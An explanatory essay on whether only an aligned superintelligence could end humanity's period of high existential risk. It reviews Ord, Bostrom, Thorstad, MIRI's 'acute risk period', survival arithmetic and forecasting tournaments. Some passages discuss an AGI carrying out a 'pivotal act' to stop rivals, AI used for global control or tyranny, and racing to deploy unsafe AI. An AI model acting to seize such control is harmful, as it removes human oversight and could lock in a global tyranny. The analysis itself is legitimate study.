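# Whether only superintelligence can end a period of high technological risk

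## The claim and the ideas behind it

Some writers on existential risk hold that modern technology has brought humanity into an unusually dangerous period, and that only an aligned superintelligence could end it for good. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it is aligned if it reliably acts as its designers, or humanity, intend. These writers argue that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and future inventions together raise the chance of catastrophe in any given year, and that if this yearly risk stays high, a catastrophe will eventually happen. They think an aligned superintelligence could lower the risk and keep it low.

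The claim matters because building a superintelligence is itself dangerous. If nothing else can end the period, humanity will have to accept that danger at some point, and the remaining questions are when and how carefully to do so. If something else can, people could put off superintelligence for a long time, or do without it.

### From Sagan to Ord

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), a book about the human future in space. He imagined a sequence of events that might occur on many planets. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and a species discovers that nature follows laws that experiments can reveal. That knowledge soon gives the species the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive the period, while others perish.

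Sagan pointed out that people on Earth have learned what their inventions can do decades after building them. Chemists invented CFCs, once common as refrigerants, in the 1920s and 1930s. Scientists discovered that these gases attack the ozone layer only in 1974, and a worldwide ban on making them began to take effect some fifteen years later. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but no one understood what a nuclear war would do to the whole planet until 1983. Sagan thought it likely that technologies then under development held further dangers, perhaps worse ones. But the CFC case also suggests that people can act on such dangers once they discover them, since governments did agree on a ban.

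He saw two ways out, restraint in the use of technology and settling other worlds so that a disaster on one would leave the rest untouched. Neither requires a superintelligence. He also considered giving up advanced technology altogether, but rejected the idea because enforcing a ban would give an elite great power, people would eventually break it, and a simpler society would be unable to stop an asteroid.

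The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view, and MacAskill (2020) traces its history in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and added that if humanity acted wisely over the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill believes Sagan influenced Parfit, though the 1984 remark came ten years before *Pale Blue Dot*. He also points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it. The only argument he found is in a 2015 talk, where Parfit said that the time before humanity settles space is the most critical, because settlement would protect humanity against a large asteroid and many other dangers.

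MacAskill separates this "Time of Perils view" from what he calls the "Value Lock-In view", which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the lock-in view, some coming technology, most likely AI that surpasses humans, will let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history. The claim that only superintelligence can end the time of perils combines Sagan's account of the danger with the lock-in view's account of how it ends. Someone may well be convinced of the danger but find that ending far-fetched.

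The philosopher Toby Ord gives the fullest modern statement of the danger in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the period from the first atomic explosion, when the threat from humanity itself overtook the threat from nature. His best guess is that humanity faced about a one in a hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century, and that the existential risk this century is about one in six. He expects the risk to be higher in each century after that if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. These are his own judgements, and he says they cannot be precise, but his conclusion depends only on their rough size. He argues that humanity cannot survive many centuries of such high risk, so the period must end soon "one way or another". Ord thinks humanity will probably get through, by building institutions with more foresight and by putting as much talent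 into governing new technologies as into inventing them. The philosopher David Thorstad has since questioned whether there are good grounds to expect such a steep fall in risk.

### Grades of catastrophe

Whether a defence is good enough depends on what it has to prevent. Extinction is the simplest case. Existential catastrophe is a wider category that includes extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave two examples that leave people alive: a collapse so complete that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains global power and nobody can escape it. A new dark age from which humanity recovers would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

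Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis uses a lower threshold, "civilizational devastation". It holds that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless the world order changes greatly. An event counts as civilizational devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

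These grades are far enough apart that a full-scale nuclear war could easily meet Bostrom's threshold without meeting Ord's. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have escalated into nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50 percent. He warns against treating that as the chance that humanity would have ended, because it is far from certain that such a war would have destroyed the species or its civilization.

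So a defence can work against one grade and fail against another. Sagan's settlements on other planets would preserve the species after a disaster on Earth, but they would not protect the billions who live here. A world government with total surveillance might prevent every mass killing, but if it turned tyrannical and could not be removed, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Similarly, a superintelligence that serves a dictator is aligned in the sense that it does what its designers intend, and it could keep everyone alive under a global tyranny.

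### State risk and transition risk

A person with a weak blood vessel in the brain faces what the literature calls a state risk. The vessel may burst on any day, and the danger adds up the longer she leaves it alone. An operation to repair it carries a transition risk, which she takes once, and if the operation succeeds the old danger is gone. Suppose the vessel has a 1% chance of bursting fatally each year and the operation kills one patient in twenty. Over forty years, leaving the vessel alone means about a one in three chance of dying from it, so a young patient does better to have the surgery, while one with three years to live does better without it. A patient who hears that surgeons are improving quickly has a reason to wait a little.

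*State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* ("step risk" is another name for transition risk). Bostrom (2026) has since used the surgical comparison himself, likening the development of superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His models suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But they are based on a "person-affecting" stance, which counts gains and losses to particular people, so they do not show what would be best for the survival of the species.

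In this analogy, the time of perils is the weak blood vessel, and building a superintelligence is the operation. The claim is that only a superintelligence can end the time of perils.

Human-made dangers may keep existential risk high year after year, though the EA Forum entry gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that most existential risk comes from entering new situations (transition risk) and little from remaining in existing ones (state risk), because natural dangers are mostly state risks and the far larger human-made dangers are mostly transition risks. That seems too quick. Ord describes American and Russian missiles kept ready to launch within ten minutes, which threaten an accidental war every year they stay that way. A long enough series of transitions also resembles a state. If every decade brings a new technology with its own danger, as Sagan's list suggests it might, yearly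 risk can stay high even though humanity has to get past each danger only once.

### Three claims in one

The view that only superintelligence can end the time of perils is really three claims:

- Persistence: without a decisive change, technology will keep yearly risk high.
- Sufficiency: an aligned superintelligence would bring yearly risk down to a very low level and keep it there.
- Necessity: nothing weaker than superintelligence could do so.

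The practical conclusion depends on persistence, sufficiency and necessity together. Without persistence, there is no lasting danger to escape. Without sufficiency, building superintelligence is a risk with no clear benefit. Without necessity, superintelligence is one option among several, and people may compare its dangers with those of the others. Necessity also gives a reason to eventually accept even poor odds of building an aligned superintelligence, because if nothing else will ever lower the yearly risk, waiting forever makes catastrophe almost certain. Anyone who thinks a less drastic remedy might work does not have this reason.

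Few people explicitly endorse the whole claim, though most writers accept some parts of it. The closest defence comes from people who argue for a "pivotal act", a single large action that ends the danger of others building a catastrophic AI, and who say that only a very capable AI could carry one out.

Ord expects risk to climb from century to century if nothing changes, but he rejects the claim that only superintelligence can end the danger. He looks instead to changes in human institutions and foresight, and his case does not depend on what an aligned superintelligence could do.

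Bostrom's position in 2014 came close to sufficiency without persistence. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, which MacAskill quotes, he wrote that the challenge of superintelligence "is probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether humanity succeeds or fails. But *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, reports that he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. Someone with this view expects superintelligence to settle the future but doesn't think the present world badly needs rescuing.

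The researcher Carl Shulman comes closest to doubting both persistence and necessity while giving AI a large role. In a 2022 comment, which the EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces, he argued that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives that long. He gave seven reasons. Wealth and technology will protect people against natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization will protect them against biological threats. Neutral countries will be able to survive a nuclear winter. Local production will let industry regrow after a disruption, and space settlement will make a local disaster survivable. Aligned AI will block threats from misaligned AI, "and many other things". Advanced technology will also make stable policies possible, such as AI police that enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions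 of years. Shulman expects these developments to work together, so his list does not imply that aligned AI alone would be enough. The list also includes both defences that need no superintelligence, such as sterilization, and others that might, such as a police force that lasts for billions of years.

Someone could also accept persistence and necessity but deny sufficiency, believing that nothing weaker than superintelligence could end the period of risk and that superintelligence could not end it either. MacAskill mentions the possibility that extinction risk will "stay high indefinitely", which would mean humanity should not expect a long future, but he does not endorse it, and the position has no prominent defender. Milder doubts about sufficiency are more common. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, lists challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring,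 such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space, and concludes that aligned superintelligence could solve some of them but not all. Some of these challenges concern how good the future is more than whether there is one, so they count against sufficiency only where a failure would be permanent and drastic.

It is odd to accept necessity but reject persistence. If risk will fall to a very low level in the ordinary course of things, something weaker than superintelligence will have lowered it, and necessity is false. The combination is consistent only if risk would settle by itself at a middle level, too low to count as a time of perils but too high for a civilization that hopes to last for millions of years. Nobody seems to have defended that forecast, although it is not absurd.

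### MIRI's acute risk period

The closest early statement of the whole argument appeared in a fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment. In a section called "strategic background", MIRI worked backward from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before.

MIRI argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to improve its judgement, because nobody yet knows what the best long-run future looks like and anyone who rushes to lock in an answer is likely to make catastrophic mistakes. In its view, humanity cannot have that stability while there is a serious chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) will destroy everything in the next few decades, because people would have to make decisions under time pressure.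 This "acute risk period" therefore has to end first, which requires some risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was to have an early AGI carry out a small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering.

MIRI had in mind a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed for those tasks. Some readers misread this as an AGI with the bare minimum of alignment. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, a follow-up post, explained that developers should work as hard as they can on safety and also limit the system's abilities, since each additional ability has to be aligned and is another way the system could fail.

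Under the plan, the first system only has to buy time. MIRI left the harder problem of aligning fully autonomous AGI for the stable period, along with the decision about what humanity wants. Whether the first system would end the acute risk period also depends on which dangers one includes. MIRI's argument focused on the threat from AGI, whereas a short definition on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, includes the whole time in which civilization could be destroyed, by nuclear war as well as by AI. An AGI that kept anyone else from building a dangerous AGI would end the period in MIRI's sense but might leave nuclear arsenals in place.

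MIRI also stopped well short of claiming that only superintelligence could end the acute risk period. It wrote that "a number of plausible future technologies" could do so, without naming them. A commenter on the follow-up post guessed that these included whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer) and ways of enhancing human intelligence. In a footnote to the appeal, MIRI allowed for other paths to a good outcome, which it considered less likely but still likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources. Even its favoured path relied on a system with deliberately limited powers, which need not be a superintelligence.

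MIRI singled out AGI because it expected somebody to build it before any other technology that could end the period of risk. That reason would be much weaker if governments managed to delay AGI long enough for one of the alternatives to come first.

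## How yearly risk adds up and how low it must fall

How long humanity could safely wait for an alternative to superintelligence depends on how fast a yearly risk adds up. A defence that looks excellent over a century may achieve little over ten thousand years, because the remaining risk accumulates each year.

### When the risk stays the same

Let h be the yearly risk, or hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if humanity has survived until then. Let S(t) be the chance of surviving for t years. Over a very short time dt, the danger removes a share h·dt of whatever chance of survival is left, so S shrinks at the rate hS. A quantity that always shrinks in proportion to its own size follows an exponential curve:

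S(t) = exp(−ht)

Suppose the risk is 20% per century, a round figure slightly above Ord's one in six. If the yearly risk h is constant, then exp(−100h) = 0.8, so h is about 0.22%. The chance of survival halves every 311 years. It is about 11% after a thousand years and about one in five billion after ten thousand.

Now suppose that a new defence permanently cuts the yearly risk by nine-tenths. The chance of survival would still halve about every 3,100 years, and after ten thousand years it would be down to the same 11%. Cutting a constant risk tenfold makes the chance of survival fall ten times more slowly, but it still falls towards zero.

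How low a constant risk has to be therefore depends on how long one hopes humanity will last:

| Time to survive | Constant yearly risk that gives an even chance | Cut needed from 0.22% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 3-fold |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 32-fold |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 3,200-fold |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion | 3.2 million-fold |

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this kind of arithmetic against a claim by Bostrom. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10^16 future lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad objects that the risk in this calculation is the total over the whole billion years, which people alive today can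 hardly control. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. Bostrom's small reduction in total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

### When the risk keeps falling

The outlook changes completely if the risk keeps shrinking. Suppose it starts at h₀ and declines at a steady rate g as defences improve. All the yearly risks from now until the end of time then add up to a finite total, h₀/g, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

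S(∞) = exp(−h₀/g)

If the yearly risk starts at 0.22% and falls by 1% a year, it halves about every 70 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 80%. Humanity then faces as much risk over its entire future as it would in one century at the starting level. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, it halves about every 700 years. The total then equals ten centuries of risk at the starting level, and the chance of long-run survival is about 11%.

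For humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, the yearly risk must approach zero fast enough. Suppose it falls to half its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on. The sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain, although humanity would have a 59% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 13% chance of lasting a million. A decline that stalls is usually worse. If the risk fell by 1% a year for two centuries and then stopped falling, the chance of survival would keep halving every 2,300 years.

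A series of improving defences can therefore end the time of perils, even though a fixed defence only buys time. This makes it harder to establish that superintelligence is necessary. Weaker measures could succeed if each generation improved on the last quickly enough, so it isn't sufficient to show, as one easily can, that no single vaccine, treaty or sensor would bring yearly risk close to zero. The same arithmetic applies to AI, so if an early AGI cut the risk tenfold with one protective act and nothing followed, humanity would still be in danger. MIRI's plan had the more modest aim of using the first system only to buy time.

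The improvement also has to cover every large danger, because separate hazards add together and long-run survival depends most on whichever shrinks slowest. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life through a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce biological risk by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad redid the calculation with an overall risk of 20% per century, so that people saved from a plague may soon die of something else. The cost rose about 400-fold, from 13 cents to $50 on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable estimate of the biological danger and from $18 to $7,100 on a less favourable one.

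### Thorstad's two models

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asked how valuable it is to reduce existential risk if the risk is as high as pessimists believe. He began with a "Simple Model", which he credited to Ord. In this model, every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1−r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth as much as four centuries of human life, and at 0.1%, nearly a thousand.

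Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later centuries as dangerous as before. The gain is f times v, the value of one century, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. The gain doesn't depend on r, the risk per century. When r is high, the cut is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter, and these effects cancel exactly. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%.

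Thorstad then looked for changes to the model that would make the gain much larger. If a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5 times the present century. An action that cut the risk by 90% in every century to come would be worth 45 times the present century. These gains are substantial but fall far short of the astronomical values that writers on existential risk often claim.

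What can produce such values is a time of perils. In Thorstad's second model, the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then drops for good to a lower post-peril risk, p. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f·v·[1 − (1−r)^N] + f·r·(1−r)^(N−1)·v·(1−p)/p

The first term counts the extra perilous centuries that people can expect to live through, and it never exceeds the value of one century. The second term is usually the one that matters. It multiplies the chance that the cut averts a catastrophe now (f·r) by the chance of getting through the remaining perilous centuries, and then by the value of the safe future beyond them. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, the formula gives these values, in centuries of human life:

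| Post-peril risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad's table has the same figures. For a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1%, the value is 16 centuries. One sentence in the penultimate draft of the paper mistakenly gives 160, which is the value for a post-peril risk of 0.01%.

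Reducing risk today is therefore extremely valuable only if the period of high risk is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have left.

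The model assumes that risk stays constant after the perilous period, so even the safe world eventually ends, after a thousand centuries on average if the risk is 0.1% per century. Anyone who expects defences to keep improving should value the safe future more highly than the model does. But this expectation needs support, and Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth can provide it.

Thorstad leaves AI out of his argument. In a footnote, he mentions that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks, but he says this possibility raises too many questions for one paper. His scepticism therefore does not apply to the sufficiency claim. Nor do his doubts about wisdom and wealth show that superintelligence is the only hope left, since he argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect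 these remedies to work, not that they will fail.

### Whether high risk would last

Thorstad treats a steep fall in risk as a surprising prediction. His critics reply that permanently high risk also needs defending. Humanity has existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, something has raised it drastically, and the claim that nothing will lower it again needs an argument. In an individual's life, a sudden grave danger such as an infection or a gunshot tends either to kill the person or to pass, so very few people live for long with a one in five chance of dying in every period.

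If large jumps in risk are rare, the best guess just after one is that conditions will stay as they are for a while. If risk rises with technology, it may well climb further. Thorstad doubts only that risk will fall both soon and to a very low level, which is one of many ways it could fall. The critics are right that neither forecast can be taken for granted, but their argument gives little reason to expect safety, which depends on what the technologies are like.

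Uncertainty about the size of the yearly risk also affects the chance of long-term survival. Suppose the risk never changes and is equally likely to be 0.22% or a hundred times lower. Humanity then has a 40% chance of lasting ten thousand years, because it would probably survive if the risk is the lower one. Putting the average of the two risks into the survival formula wrongly gives a chance of about one in 80,000. People alive after the first thousand years should be 90% confident that the risk is the lower one. So the claim that waiting makes catastrophe almost certain holds only for someone who is sure that the risk is high and will stay high.

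### Estimates of the risk

Ord attributes more than half of his one-in-six risk to unaligned AI, which he puts at one in ten. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, subtracts this and gets one in fifteen for everything else, or about 0.08% a year. At that rate, the chance of survival halves every 870 years. On Ord's numbers, a world that held off dangerous AI but was otherwise no safer than today would have centuries to find other remedies. It would also be safer delaying superintelligence for as long as each extra year of preparation cut the risk of the eventual attempt by more than 0.08 percentage points. Both conclusions rest on the large assumption that the delay can be enforced.

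Ord's figures are one person's judgement. The most careful attempt to collect many people's judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants exchanged arguments and competed for prizes. About half were experts in relevant fields, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. The institute has since put similar questions to a standing panel of AI experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026. In both projects, a "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The last column below converts each estimate into a constant yearly risk, although the forecasters did not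 assume that the risk is constant.

| Who | Outcome | Probability | As a constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| Median tournament expert, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Median tournament superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Median tournament expert, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
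| Median tournament superforecaster, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Median panel expert, 2026, if AI advances rapidly | Catastrophe by 2100 | 15% | 0.22% |

At the superforecasters' estimate of yearly extinction risk, humanity's chance of survival would halve only every 5,400 years. It is debatable whether this counts as a "time of perils". The risk is too high for a species that hopes to last a million years, but it leaves a lot of time to act.

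The forecasters also disagree about where the danger lies. According to figures that a commenter drew from the tournament report, superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100. Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. This disagreement is far too large to come from the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe.

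Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they would not live to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made extreme predictions for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

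Part of the gap may come from who took part. Commenters on the tournament announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement takes a strong interest in existential risk. About half of the experts also dropped out. The format of the question can also affect estimates. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. The tournament's participants were more used to probabilities, so the format probably affected them less, but nobody knows how much less.

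Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 of the 172 questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The results do not settle who is right about extinction, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk.

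The 2026 panel is more useful for seeing how the risk might change over time, because it separates slow from rapid progress. In the slow case, AI by 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%, which imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and about half that over the next fifty years. The slow case follows the same pattern at a much lower level. This looks like a mild time of perils, but the evidence is thin because it rests on a few rounded medians and the forecasts stop at 2100.

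The median expert on the panel attributes about two-thirds of the total catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid case and about 30% in the slow case. The rest would presumably remain without AI. Some panellists objected that AI is becoming so entangled with every other danger that dividing the risk this way makes little sense.

Other recent surveys are harder to compare with these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question had no end date, so the answers can't be converted into a yearly risk. The organizers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI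 risk are not a random sample.

In a study that the University of Queensland (2026) announced in June, surveyed experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if nobody acts. The bar for catastrophe was far lower here, at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. With pragmatic safety measures, the experts put only five kinds above 10%. They evidently think that ordinary precautions can reduce the risk a good deal, at least for dangers of this size and over a few years.

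### Putting a price on a biological time of perils

Clancy, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm. He focused on the danger that advances in biology will let small groups build viruses deadlier than any in nature. He calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils" and infers from the forecasts that it will start around 2038. Faster science would bring that date forward, but it would also make people richer and healthier.

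Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent who could pause science for a year, which would delay the perils by a year. Without the pause, the child faces an additional chance d of dying in a biological disaster during that year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. A year of science improves the grandchild's life by about 0.39%, with 0.125 percentage points coming from higher income and the rest from living longer. The loss and the gain are equal when d is about 0.2%. In his fuller models, the break-even point is between 0.13% and 0.15%.

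Both groups of forecasters expect much less danger than that. Clancy calculates that the perils would raise each person's annual chance of dying by 0.0021 percentage points according to the superforecasters, and by 0.0385 according to the experts. That is equivalent to an extra pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 every 48 years for the superforecasters, and every two and a half years for the experts. But if these deaths were the only harm, faster science would be worth it whichever group is right.

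Extinction changes this, because it destroys everything that would have come later. The experts put the risk at about 0.023% a year, 143 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. Clancy measures the value of the long-run future in years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' estimate, pausing science makes sense only if that future is worth more than roughly 19,000 to 91,000 such years, depending on how he models health. On the experts' estimate, 95 to 470 years is enough. Many people would say that humanity has more than a few centuries of good life ahead, so the case for a pause depends on which group to believe.

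Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being closer to the truth. He notes that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. He also suspects that the more worried participants are generally pessimistic. The third of participants most concerned about AI thought a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, fourteen times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as the least concerned third did, although the two risks have no obvious connection. In an older study, experts' central estimates implied almost three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and there was apparently one. The suspicion of pessimism seems the strongest of these points, because the track record covers very few events and later scoring of the tournament found no sign that better forecasters worry less about the long run.

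In his main model, the perils end only when the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide, an assumption close to the necessity claim. He gives this change a 2% chance each year, mostly because of transformative AI, so the average wait is 50 years. Over that time, even the experts' rate adds up to only about a 1% chance of extinction from engineered disease. If the perils never ended, the same rate would halve humanity's chance of survival every 3,000 years.

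But Clancy does not think AI is the only way to end the perils, and he also considers whether ordinary science could do it. American funding for infectious disease research grew sharply after the AIDS epidemic and again when officials began to fear bioterrorism. During the pandemic, about 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 dealt with Covid-19. If engineered viruses became an obvious threat, researchers would probably turn to them just as quickly, and faster science might then shorten the dangerous period.

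The tournament offers some support for this. Clancy adjusted the forecasts to leave out futures in which transformative AI arrives or humanity dies out from some other cause. In the remaining futures, the experts' yearly risk of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity rises from 0.18% in the 2020s to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.13% in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' figures change little, from 0.04% to 0.06% and then 0.05%. Only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity, and Clancy warns that the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. Still, the experts, who were more worried about engineered pandemics than the superforecasters, expected the yearly risk to fall by about two-thirds from its peak without transformative AI.

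## Why new technology might keep risk high

The tournament's experts expected the risk from engineered pandemics, a known danger, to fall after 2050, but the persistence claim also covers dangers that nobody has discovered yet. If every century of research produces something at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons, progress against the old dangers will not make humanity safe. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known attempt to explain how that could happen.

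### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many balls but no black ones, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than special care. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

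In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

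In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers that nuclear weapons can be made with materials as common as glass and batteries. He would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong equipment. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and any survivors who rebuild face the same danger once they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

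A calculation in Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) makes the scenario seem less fanciful. A one-kiloton explosion releases about four trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost only around $50,000. Energy is therefore a small part of the cost of a bomb programme. The obstacle is the material, and no one could have known about that obstacle before physicists had studied the atom in detail.

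### The hypothesis and its conditions

Bostrom's formal statement does not mention the urn. It is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition. By this he means a world order with three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch people closely enough, or step in quickly enough, to make it virtually impossible for individuals and small groups to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
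- Limited global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between countries, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Today's world has all of these features. Bostrom's threshold for deaths, 15% of humanity, is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He set it below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes to the world order. He thought that even people who distrust surveillance or world government would accept a good deal of either to prevent the loss of whole regions.

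He calls the truth of the hypothesis an "open question", although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Even if it is true, a civilization that changes its world order enough could still live with the dangerous capabilities.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by who causes the devastation and why.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", individuals or small groups with very unusual motives, is extremely likely to cause devastation. These attackers don't need to coordinate with one another. The standard example is "easy nukes", nuclear weapons that are easy to make. The more damage a single attack does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one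 bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. But if the same team could make a germ in that time that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, so groups with the will to use them have existed.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because nobody could reliably find its missile submarines, and many strategists believe this kept the Cold War stable. If submarines had been easy to track, launches very hard to detect, and one explosion enough to destroy many enemy missiles, the side that struck first would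 have escaped largely unharmed, or might at least have believed it would. Both governments could have preferred peace and still gone to war out of fear that the other would strike first. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could create a similar problem, where the leading developer must choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

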